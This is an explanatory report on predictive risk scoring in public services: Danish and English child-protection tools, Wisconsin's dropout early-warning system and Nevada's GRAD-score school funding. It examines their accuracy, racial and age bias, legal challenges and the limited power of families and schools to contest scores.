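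Some parents would need more than a chance to correct errors. Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother who spoke to The Markup, grew up in foster care and once checked herself into a psychiatric ward. Both facts are true, so she would need to know how much such facts counted and be able to argue that they have little bearing on how she cares for her daughter now. A useful explanation would include what the model predicts, how often its flags are wrong and which facts raised the family's ranking. The reviewer would also explain the reasons for each extra step, since those steps affect the family more than the ranking does.

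Finally, a reviewer would need the power to correct a mistake in the record, have the software score the case again and reconsider any action that followed from the mistake. A caseworker who has never seen the score cannot explain or correct it, and the data team has no reported channel for hearing from parents. New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require government agencies to tell people when they use an automated tool on them and allow those people to contest the decision. After ending its programme, Illinois's DCFS considered moving in the opposite direction by asking legislators to let it keep records of past unproven allegations.

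## Denmark and England: councils' prediction tools that were blocked, tested or dropped

The scores in the American and Japanese cases cover only children whom somebody has already reported. A council can also score every family in its records to look for children at risk whom nobody has reported. Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality on the edge of Copenhagen, planned such a search in 2017 but never ran it. A second Danish project scored reports as they arrived, and several English councils also experimented with prediction.

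### Searching a whole population

The main argument for searching for at-risk children is that reports come late. In Gladsaxe, staff often first identified struggling children at eight to twelve years old, although separate departments had noticed signs earlier, according to Kristensen's case study of the project, *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (2022). A Danish municipal manager quoted in *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023) thought prediction would let staff approach families more gently.

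Prevention programmes have a related reason to use predictive models. Maltreatment is uncommon even among families who meet the usual criteria for intensive home visits, so a programme has to visit many families to prevent a few cases. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for Hello Baby, the Allegheny County programme that uses a model to decide which families to offer early support.

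The same rarity makes a search less accurate. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Danish authorities removed the child from home within four months of a report in 3.6% of cases. The figure for all Danish children was about 0.1%. The table applies the same hypothetical model to 100,000 reported children and 100,000 children from the whole population. In both groups, the model flags half of the children whom authorities will remove and 5% of the others.

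| | Reported children | All children |
|---|---|---|
| Will be removed | 3,600 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 50 |
| False flags | 4,820 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 1% |

A reviewer would have to open about 5,000 files to find 50 children. A real search would require fewer files per child if it looked for a more common problem than removal. Even so, most of the families the council contacted would have done nothing to prompt the contact, and the council would have processed everyone's records to find them.

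An unnamed Latin American country has scored 3.9 million children with a model that uses 280 variables from seven government sources, including school records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, report that their organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020 and found that in practice it detected poverty. It also often scored children from groups missing from the data used to build it. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but nobody has released it, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

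### Gladsaxe's points

Gladsaxe planned to combine records that its departments held separately, such as parents' employment history, substance abuse, missed appointments with dentists and health nurses, and earlier reports about a child. Software would add up points for each family. Alfter's *Denmark* lists some of the point values.

| Risk indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental illness | 3,000 |
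| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

Divorce also counted. On these values, an unemployed parent who had missed two doctor's appointments and one dentist's appointment would score 2,800 points, less than a parent with a mental illness. The list gives one value for mental illness, however mild or well treated.

A caseworker would then have contacted the highest-scoring families and offered voluntary help. Managers stressed that staff would see only these families, and a slide for the project pictured everyone else's data in a "statistical black hole". Ratner and Schrøder observe in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* that, on this view, a computer's profiling becomes surveillance only when an employee learns who the person is. The design would have kept employees from browsing their neighbours' records, but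 also from noticing that a child with a low score was in danger.

The municipality needed an exemption from the rule that citizens must consent before it merges their data. Its council approved the application in September 2017 by 24 votes to 1. Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande municipalities also sought exemptions. In December the interior ministry refused. It liked the idea, but wanted to change the law for the whole country instead of making an exception for one municipality.

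The government's support harmed the project more than the refusal did. On 1 March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in a plan to combat what it called ghettos. The plan would have used such a tool to find children of parents from countries "with other parenting traditions where violence is legal". The newspaper Politiken reported on the points system, and people began joking that single parents had better not miss the dentist. Several parties withdrew their support, and by December a spokesman for one of the governing parties said the proposal had been shelved.

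Gladsaxe closed the project in early 2019. Kristensen attributes this to intense media attention, fading support in parliament and concern for residents' trust in the municipality. Both Kristensen and Ratner and Schrøder, who interviewed the people involved and read internal documents, found that the points system never got beyond development, although Alfter writes as if it had been put into use. Nobody therefore knows how accurate it would have been, and Danish politicians rejected the idea of the search rather than its results.

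### A second opinion on each report

Danish municipalities must assess every report of concern about a child within 24 hours, and the number of reports rose by 42% between 2015 and 2019. To help with these assessments, researchers built a tool called Decision Support, modelled on Allegheny's. It scored only reported children, using only information that caseworkers could already look up.

The researchers fitted the model to about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within 180 days: a placement outside the home, a report of something serious such as abuse, or the start of a preventive measure. Preventive measures range from foster care to practical help for parents or a place in a youth club, so some of the children counted as maltreated had only received support.

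Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. A caseworker first rated the risk from 1 to 10, then saw the tool's score on a scale from green to red and could change the rating. The caseworker still made the decision. Nobody told parents or children about the tool or offered them a way to opt out. According to the project's documents, asking for consent would make the tool unusable.

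Caseworkers changed their rating in 21% of cases, or about 44 of the 208. In one case, involving a 16-year-old who had committed a crime, the caseworker first gave a rating of 4, the tool gave 10, and the caseworker moved to 8. In another, involving a two-year-old who was suspected of being neglected, the caseworker gave a rating of 9 and kept it even though the tool gave 1. Staff did not follow the tool blindly, but the trial did not establish whether their changes made the ratings more accurate.

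Some of the disagreement arose because caseworkers used the scale differently from the tool. The tool's scores were ranks, with a tenth of past predictions in each band. Caseworkers rated severity, and about half of their final ratings were 5, 6 or 7. Their ratings would often have differed from the tool's scores even if both had put the children in exactly the same order. Caseworkers also told the researchers that one number could not show both whether a child was safe now and what would happen in the long run if the family got no help.

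### What the 2024 audit found

For *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the tool's formula through a freedom of information request. They did not get the data, and the developers declined to share their code or evaluation results, so they calculated the scores that made-up children would receive.

The published formula has nine inputs. Rearranged and rounded, its main terms are:

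raw score = −0.035 + 0.011 × age + 0.044 × reports in the past 90 days + 0.148 if the report concerns physical or sexual abuse + 0.102 if it concerns a parent's substance abuse

Smaller groups of terms cover older reports, crimes by the child, and past help and placements. The software then converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10. One recent report adds about as much to the score as four years of age, so a child's age can affect the score more than what people have reported.

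| Invented child | Raw score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old, no reports | 0.155 | 8 |
| 12-year-old, one less serious report, such as truancy | 0.143 | 7 |
| Newborn, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 0.111 | 6 |

The first row makes the tool look somewhat worse than it is, because a caseworker would never score a child whom nobody had reported. But the problem remains without that row. The same formula would give a 17-year-old with one report of truancy a 9, three points more than the newborn.

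The case of the two-year-old in the trial is more troubling because it was real. Hansen and colleagues worked out that the child's score of 1 could only have come from age, since any other factor would have raised it to at least 2. The suspicion of neglect that brought the child to the caseworker therefore seems to have added nothing to the score.

The auditors call this age discrimination. Older children may be more likely to be placed or reported again, which is what the model predicts, but the auditors didn't have the data to measure how often its scores were wrong. Rosholm and colleagues note that removals in Denmark are most common among teenagers and shortly after birth. A formula that adds the same amount for every year of age can't represent both peaks, so it probably underrated newborns even as a prediction of officials' decisions.

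Other criticisms in the audit carry less weight. One is that a placement in the past year lowers the score while a placement in the past five years raises it, but a placement in the past year counts under both headings, so it raises the score overall. Another is that the developers standardised the data before splitting it into parts for fitting and testing the model, which lets information leak between the two. With 120,000 reports split at random, the averages in both parts would have been almost the same, so this probably made little difference.

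### How the Danish trials ended

A magazine had found the age problem with the help of a science student and made it public before the audit. In 2021, a specialist in administrative law then argued that using the tool on real cases was illegal. Danish authorities must consider in each case which information about a child they need, and a model that always collects the same items makes this impossible.

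The state's attorney disagreed and confirmed in March 2022 that the tests had a legal basis. The researchers stopped the tests anyway. Their project manager told Ratner and Schrøder that the team would not go on "if there is any doubt about the legality", and that it expected more criticism if it did. The team planned instead to test the tool only on invented cases in workshops.

Two other municipalities, which Ratner and Schrøder do not name, had watched these disputes and chose a more limited use of software. Theirs searched incoming email for urgent reports. One of them, which received about 7,000 reports a year, worried that the software's labels would sway its staff, so it showed them the labels only at weekly meetings, after they had prioritised the reports. This kept the labels from influencing the staff's decisions, but it also meant the labels couldn't speed up or correct those decisions.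 The software proved inaccurate and caseworkers did not trust it, but the municipality kept it running in the background to learn from it.

The other municipality introduced its software to staff as a new colleague called Naomi Notifications that needed their feedback to improve. Staff treated it as a search box and gave no feedback. It began to mark emails wrongly, and they stopped using it. A new manager later asked about the cost, 40,000 kroner a year, and the municipality dropped the software.

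### Hackney, Bristol and the English test

The London borough of Hackney bought its Early Help Profiling System from the company Xantura to identify families who might need support before a crisis. The council dropped the system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits", according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Bristol's Think Family Database combined council, police and other records on tens of thousands of families, and analysts used it to score children's risk of harms such as sexual exploitation.

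The best public evidence on whether such models work in England is a test published in September 2020 by What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body. The organisation spent 18 months building models with four councils, one each in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. Each council chose two outcomes to predict. One such outcome was whether a case that staff had closed would come back within 12 months and lead to a child protection plan or to the child entering care.

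All eight predictions concerned children already known to social services, so the test did not cover screening the whole population. The researchers tried the models with and without the text of social workers' reports. They also fitted the models only to older cases and tested them on newer ones, as a council would have to do in practice.

In *Machine learning in children's services*, Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) defined success before they began as an average precision above 0.65. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are right across all the thresholds a council might choose. A model that ranked children at random would score about the base rate, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes. The researchers considered 0.65 too low for real use, but none of their 24 models reached it.

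On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If a council applied a model with this average performance to 1,000 cases, of which 50 would lead to the outcome, the model would flag 25 cases, 15 of them wrongly, and miss 40 of the 50.

| | Outcome happens | Outcome does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 935 | 975 |

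Flagged children in this example are eight times as likely as the average child to have the outcome, which is much better than guessing, though some of the real models did worse than the average. But the 40 missed children matter more. The researchers feared that a missing flag could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern, the same danger as with the low score in Tsu.

Another measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), can give a very different impression. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who has the outcome above one who does not. Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65. Clayton and colleagues call such scores an "easy win" because most children are not at risk and are easy to identify as such.

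Somerset council reported that an algorithm for spotting cases likely to recur had a "success rate of 95%", according to Community Care. If 5% of cases recur, software that never flags anyone is also right 95% of the time, so the figure means little unless the council also says how many recurring cases the algorithm finds.

The test was limited because it compared the models with a fixed number, not with social workers facing the same decisions, who also miss children. It also could not show how workers would have used the scores, which the Colorado trials did measure. *Comment research on machine learning in children’s social care*, from the Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS), points out that the researchers never claimed to show that such models could not work. Shafiq's *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes for children*, a reply to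 the test by Xantura's chief executive, argues that the approach can help families in practice. As the head of a supplier, he was well placed to publish the figures that would settle the question. Michael Sanders, who ran What Works and co-wrote the study, had asked for such figures, saying that anyone who believed in these models should "transparently publish how effective" they are.

### Does newer work change the result?

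The strongest challenge is a new Danish model, which Rosholm, who also led the Decision Support project, and his colleagues built from 173,044 reports. It predicts whether authorities will remove the child within four months, with an AUC above 0.87. Children with higher predicted risk were also more likely to have problems such as mental illness, criminal charges and absence from school. The model worked well even with few inputs, so the result does not depend entirely on Denmark's unusually complete records.

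The new model ranks cases better than most of the English models did, but that does not show it would have passed the English test. The hypothetical model at the start of this section has an AUC of about 0.88, yet only 27% of its flags on reported children are right.

Rosholm and colleagues also examined reports where caseworkers did not intervene during the four-month investigation. In 15% of these, an intervention followed soon afterwards, which the researchers count as a caseworker mistake. More than 60% of those children were in the top fifth of predicted risk, so a second look at high-risk cases might have brought help sooner. But a later intervention does not prove that the first decision was wrong, because a family's situation can change. Many other children in the top fifth may also never have needed help.

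In the English test, adding the text of case notes improved some models and made others worse. This finding is the part of the test most likely to be out of date, because software now reads documents far better than it did in 2020. Sanders suspected that social workers' writing changes as staff leave and methods alter. Better software might handle those changes better, but it would not prevent them. Until someone repeats the test and publishes measures of missed children and false alarms, the 2020 result remains the best guide for English councils.

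### Staff who ignored the score

Thea Snow studied how children's services staff used predictive tools, and her slides appear as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*. More than a third of the practitioners ignored the tool, and very few deferred to it. Snow notes that the study was small, so the proportions are rough, but they are consistent with the Danish trial, where caseworkers kept their own rating in about four out of five cases.

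Snow hoped to see what she calls "artificing", which means combining a tool's advice with one's own professional judgement instead of obeying or ignoring the tool. The word plays on "satisficing", an older term for settling on a good enough choice when time and information are short. A social worker who artifices might see an unexpectedly high score, look again at the family's history, and decide whether the score reflects a present danger or a problem the family has already solved.

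Combining a worker's judgment with a tool's advice does not guarantee a good decision. Snow distinguishes expert artificing from biased artificing, in which workers' prejudices affect how they use the advice, as in the experiment where a teacher's name changed how people treated a low score. One of her main findings is that bias persists when staff have a tool.

Snow recommends introducing a tool with an awareness of the pressures staff already face, helping them understand it, and leaving them free to decide. These are sensible conditions for a tool that works. But her guide is about getting more staff to use the advice, and how to do that should depend on how good the advice is. Staff who ignore a model that misses four in five children at risk may be right to do so. If few staff use a model, the council should check the model's accuracy before trying to change their behaviour.

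What Works polled 129 social workers about possible uses of prediction. Only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help, and 34% said nobody should use such tools.

### England in 2026

The British government supports councils that want to use AI in children's social care and has not banned risk scores. Its *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) advises them on involving families in design, sharing data, reducing bias, testing, oversight and buying from suppliers. Each council decides whether to build or buy a tool. An ethics review commissioned by What Works had gone further in January 2020, recommending national standards and no use without ethical oversight, according to the University of Oxford's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children’s social care*.

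The Local Government Association's national survey of councils, *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (July 2026), asked whether children's services used AI "for any work, tasks or processes", which tools they used, and whether they had a strategy and guidance for staff. A council that uses AI only to write up visits would answer yes to the first question, so a high adoption rate would not mean that many councils use AI to score families.

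Some lawyers want the government to slow down. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the family law barrister Baljinder Bath argues for a pause. The Danish dispute shows why lawyers might object even to an accurate model. The specialist who challenged Decision Support argued that the authorities had no right to collect the same data about every reported child, not that the tool's scores were wrong.

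### Who can refuse a system

Parliament has the greatest power to refuse a system because it can withhold the legal permission the system needs, which decided the outcome in Gladsaxe. But parliament votes only when a project needs a new law or an exemption. Decision Support needed neither because it used data that caseworkers could already see, and the English councils went ahead under existing law.

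Data protection authorities can order a public body to stop using personal data unlawfully. The Danish authority has ruled on which facts a credit-scoring company may use, and required the company to disclose the decisive ones to people who complain. It could presumably ask the same of a council. According to the published accounts, however, it did not stop any of the Danish child-welfare projects.

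Councillors control the budget and can reject a prediction tool before it is built. Gladsaxe's vote suggests that they may not reject it, at least when officials present the project as a way to help children and residents have not yet heard of it. Hackney's council withdrew its system only after spending money on it and finding that it was not delivering the expected benefits. Councillors could judge a tool better if they insisted, before signing a contract, on seeing how many at-risk children the model misses and how many of its flags are wrong.

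Staff can refuse a tool by not using it, as they did with Naomi Notifications. This protects families from bad advice only as long as every worker does it. The tool also stays in place for new colleagues, who may trust it more, and managers get no explanation of what is wrong with it. Developers can also stop working on a tool, as the Decision Support team did even though the state's attorney had said they could continue.

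Families had the least power. Parents in the Danish trial could not refuse the score because they did not know about it. Gladsaxe wanted permission to merge parents' records without asking them, so parents there could have turned down help but could not have stopped the search of their records.

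## Wisconsin and Nevada: statewide scores of pupils' risk of not graduating

A state education department holds records on every pupil in its public schools, so it can score all of them, as Gladsaxe planned to do with its families. Wisconsin scored pupils until 2023 to help schools find those who might not graduate. Nevada uses scores to decide which pupils qualify their schools for extra funding. Wisconsin teachers could disregard a score, but a Nevada teacher's opinion has no effect on the funding.

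### A colour beside each name

In 2011, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The governor instead cut school funding by nearly $800 million. In 2012 the department began piloting software called the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), hoping to narrow the state's racial gaps. A decade later, 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black pupils.

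DEWS gave each pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finishing high school within four years of starting it. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results. The model also used the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that these attributes included race, gender and family income.

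The department set a threshold of 78.5 and allowed a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most pupils. Pupils who scored below about 75.5 were therefore labelled red (high risk), those above about 81.5 green (low risk), and those in between yellow. Schools received provisional labels at the start of the year and final ones once the previous year's data were complete.

The department advised schools to deal with pupils marked red before those marked yellow but did not require them to do anything. It called the score "a starting point for inquiry" and told staff to combine it with their local knowledge. The screen also rated each pupil's attendance, behaviour, school moves and test results separately, which gave staff more specific information to work with. But several administrators told The Markup that they had received little training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure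 it out'", said Sara Croney, a district superintendent. Perdomo and colleagues credit the department with expanding its training and online materials but think schools needed fuller instructions.

Middle schools in the city of Racine once used the labels to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A label meant to get a pupil help could therefore also mark them as a troublemaker.

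Staff with a district login could see the scores, and school counsellors used them mainly to sort pupils entering ninth grade. They could ignore a label without giving a reason, but only the department could withdraw the system. No published account describes a step for telling pupils or parents, and the pupils The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that DEWS existed.

### How well the labels sorted pupils

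Perdomo and colleagues obtained the department's data on about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes were known. They posted their study in 2023 and published it in 2025. The table applies the rates in the 2023 version to 1,000 typical pupils.

| Label | Pupils | Graduate on time | Do not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

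Pupils labelled red were about ten times as likely as those labelled green not to graduate on time. But about seven in ten red-labelled pupils did graduate on time, and about half of all pupils who did not had a yellow or green label. The model's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy also used in the English test, was 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in an earlier paper on the system.

The scores were better at ranking pupils than at estimating their chances of graduating. The department told staff that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils had graduated. Taken literally, the scores greatly understated pupils' chances. About 80% of non-White pupils with scores near 60 graduated on time, as did about 80% of White pupils with scores near 35.

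These figures also show a bias in the ranking. With the same 80% chance of graduating, a White pupil would have scored about 35 and a non-White pupil about 60. Both would have been labelled red, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupil first.

### Did a red label help?

To test whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Comparing all red pupils with all green ones could not show this, because red pupils were already at greater risk. A pupil who scored 75.4 is almost the same as one who scored 75.6, but the first was labelled red and the second yellow. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, any sudden jump in graduation there is the effect of the label.

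The researchers used pupils within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged on at least once a year, and fitted this equation:

graduated = α + τ × Red + γ × distance + β × (Red × distance)

"Red" is 1 for a pupil labelled red and 0 for a pupil labelled yellow. "Distance" is how far the score is from the cut-off. The terms with γ and β allow for graduation rising gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side, and τ is the remaining jump at the cut-off.

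| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Green to yellow | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had "no effect" on graduation rates for high-risk pupils. That overstates the findings, which were too uncertain to show whether there was an effect.

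The comparison also captures only some of the system's possible effects. Staff could see the score as well as the colour, and a sensible counsellor would treat pupils with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike. A pupil with a score of 30 might have gained more or less from the system than one near the cut-off. If the 4.8-point gain applied to every red pupil, it would raise the state's graduation rate by about half a point, because only 11% of pupils were red.

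### How an accurate prediction can change nothing

A prediction helps a pupil only if a series of other things also happen. Suppose the software flags 1,000 pupils who are all truly at risk.

1. Staff look at the labels of 670 of them.
2. For half of these, or 335, the label tells staff something they had not already noticed from the pupil's absences and grades.
3. The school has a tutor or counsellor free for 40% of the 335, which is 134 pupils.
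4. The help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points.

About 13 more of the 1,000 pupils graduate, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. The Wisconsin study could not have detected an effect that small. A more accurate model would change which pupils are on the list, but it would not free up a tutor or make the tutoring work better.

The first of these figures roughly matches Wisconsin, where about two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. The other figures are invented, but each step could plausibly have failed there. The department had failed to get the money it wanted for struggling districts. Schools also couldn't change some of the facts behind a score, such as race and family income. Some yellow pupils may have received the same help as red ones, in which case the label made no difference even if the help worked.

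Accuracy can even be a sign that nothing has changed, because every red pupil whom a school rescued would count as a false alarm.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They fitted one model to individual and school-level data, and another only to data about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% each model ranked as most at risk.

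| | Individual and school facts | School and district facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The two models identified groups with fairly similar risk, but not the same pupils. The school-level model gives every pupil in the same setting the same score, so it misses struggling pupils in successful schools. The researchers think these pupils can rely more on staff, because staff there have fewer other pupils to worry about.

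They argue that the simpler model would do as much good. If help adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, as long as that chance is not already close to 100%, then helping 4,400 pupils produces about 220 more graduates whichever model is used to choose them. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. The individual model's group included about 300 more pupils who would not graduate, and if help works best for pupils in the most trouble, finding them matters. But the school-level group was closer to passing and might have responded better. Nobody has tested which group would benefit more.

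The stronger argument for starting with schools is that a few of them account for a large share of the problem. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma. The state can identify these schools without machine learning, and some remedies, such as smaller classes, can only be introduced across a whole school. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying this result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

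### False alarms and what a label does to a pupil

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. It also reported that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found the scores more accurate for non-White pupils. Both findings can be right because there are two ways to measure false alarms. The figures below are for a hypothetical 1,000 Black and 1,000 White pupils, using the state's actual graduation rates for each group.

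| | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 710 | 940 |
| Red label | 400 | 80 |
| Red label, but graduate on time | 200 | 60 |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 50% | 75% |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 28% | 6% |

In this example, a red label is more reliable for a Black pupil, yet a Black pupil who is going to graduate is over four times as likely to get one. Which measure matters more depends on what the label leads to. An unnecessary label does little harm if it brings tutoring, but if it lowers teachers' expectations, it harms many capable Black pupils.

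A teacher who expects a pupil to fail might set easier work or give up sooner, which would help the prediction come true. Kennise Perry, who attended schools in Milwaukee and thought they had probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup that people who cared about her had given her a second chance. She said of pupils labelled high-risk, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Mia Townsend, another former Milwaukee pupil, argued in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state should instead use such data to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas.

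These are reasonable fears, but nobody measured whether the labels changed teachers' expectations. The graduation study's confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 2 points, which is evidence against a large overall harm, at least near the cut-off. The study cannot rule out that lower expectations offset some of the benefit of extra help, or that labels hurt pupils in ways that did not affect graduation.

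Staff could not easily correct for the use of race, because many did not know about it. The department's guide to DEWS did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals were key inputs. When The Markup contacted the Cudahy district, staff said that counsellors were "excited about this resource". After seeing the findings, the superintendent wrote that this "certainly changes my perspective".

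The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the system was racist, calling it "math that reflects our systems". She said the department needed such tools because the education system itself was systemically racist. On PBS Wisconsin, the department said it used the past to predict the future so as to "change course in the present". A model can reveal an inequality without having caused it, but this defence works only if the labels lead to help, which the department had not shown. Swetz also told The Markup that it had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system, but did not say what it had misunderstood.

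Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Markup (2023) that under American civil rights law, a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout might be such an interest, but the argument is hard to make for a tool with no demonstrated benefit.

### Wisconsin switches the system off

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation. In a letter to districts, the department said it wanted to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff". The letter did not mention race or errors. The timing suggests a connection with the criticism but does not prove one. The department told schools to use local data instead, and its website still described the scores as unavailable in August 2026.

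Wisconsin's graduation rate has not fallen since DEWS was switched off. IB Madison's *Wisconsin high school graduation rates increase* reports that 92% of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the state began using its current measure in 2009–10. This is weak evidence about the effect of switching DEWS off, because most of those pupils had passed through grades 6 to 9 while it was still running.

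### Nevada attaches money to the score

Nevada gives schools extra money for pupils it counts as "at risk". It used to identify them mainly by low family income. Lawmakers then changed the definition to the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate", as quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. The state identifies that fifth using a score from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies its pupil record system.

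The company's GRAD score runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means a higher risk of not graduating. The Nevada Independent reported a cut-off of 72. The software considers about 75 factors, including grades, lateness, absences and changes of address. The state takes a count around 1 October and excludes pupils who already bring their school extra funding because they are learning English or need special education. Each remaining pupil adds 35% of the basic funding amount, or $3,294 in fiscal year 2025, according to Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*. The money goes to the district or charter school.

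The number of at-risk pupils fell by more than three-quarters. Starting figures in news reports range from over 240,000 to 288,000. The counts and totals in the table come from the Nevada Department of Education.

| | Pupils funded as at risk | Total at-risk money | Money per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24, using the score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
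| 2024–25, using the score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

Nevada nearly tripled the total funding while cutting the number of pupils who qualified for it. Guy Hobbs, who chairs the state's Commission on School Funding, defends the narrower group, arguing that money "gets diluted" when it is spread over too many pupils. If the state had divided the 2023–24 total among everyone in the old group, schools would have received about $728 per pupil, which would pay for little tutoring.

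Opponents say the state first decided how many pupils to flag, then chose which ones. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, obtained records in which Infinite Campus promoted a score that customers could adjust to match the number of pupils they wanted to serve. The law supports part of this criticism because it fixes the share of pupils flagged at a fifth. The state would flag as many pupils even if everyone's prospects improved, and a pupil can lose the status because others have fallen behind. An income limit also reflects a decision about how many children to fund, but whether a family falls below it does not depend on other families' incomes.

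### Half the pupils change in a year

Tanner and colleagues compared the 2022–23 and 2023–24 counts, which set funding for the following years. The total hardly changed, but 47% of the pupils in the first count were not in the second. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the state had used direct certification, which identifies pupils whose families receive certain public benefits.

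| Why pupils left the at-risk group | GRAD score | Direct certification (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| No longer met the measure | 27% | 12% |
| Left the state's public schools | 17% | 14% |
| Moved to another funding category | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 47% | 28% |

Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* calls this "punishing success", because pupils who improve with extra help no longer qualify for the money that paid for it. That may be true of some of the 27%, but the figures do not show why their scores changed. Targeting is also partly meant to move money away from pupils who have recovered. The timing is harder to defend, because schools are funded on the previous year's count. By the time the money arrives, almost half of the pupils counted no longer qualify, and schools get nothing yet for newly eligible pupils.

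The changes were largest outside Las Vegas. The number of pupils counted as at risk fell by only 49, from 53,670, in Clark County, which includes the city, but by 36% in Washoe County, which includes Reno. Washoe's at-risk funding fell from $15.4 million to $10.4 million, still more than twice the $4.3 million it had received under the old definition. A district representative told lawmakers that the district had kept its existing programmes, but warned that it could not easily absorb such changes every year.

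Tanner and colleagues think the score targets need more precisely than income does, but they assume that the score predicts graduation accurately. Their evidence is that flagged pupils tend to do badly in other ways. For example, 60% of them scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other pupils. This makes the score plausible, but testing it properly would require publishing how many flagged and unflagged pupils graduated.

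Nevada's software flagged 46% of Black pupils and 9% of White pupils. A similar pattern in Wisconsin led to complaints about stigma, but in Nevada a flag brings the school money, so failing to flag a pupil at real risk does more harm than flagging a pupil by mistake. Nevada originally used race and gender as factors but later removed them.

### What a Nevada school can contest

District officials can see their pupils' scores at any time, and the list of factors is public, but the weight given to each factor is secret. According to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, Selena Torres, a state assemblywoman who runs a charter school, said school leaders could not tell why the state considered a pupil at risk, which made it harder to plan suitable help. She also feared that schools might not be entering all the relevant information, and that a small change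 could decide whether a school was funded.

A school can presumably correct a wrong absence record before the October count. But it can't calculate how much the correction changes the score or argue that the formula gives absences too much weight. None of the published accounts describes a way for a school or parent to appeal a score. Under the old system, parents at least knew their own income and could dispute a mistake about it.

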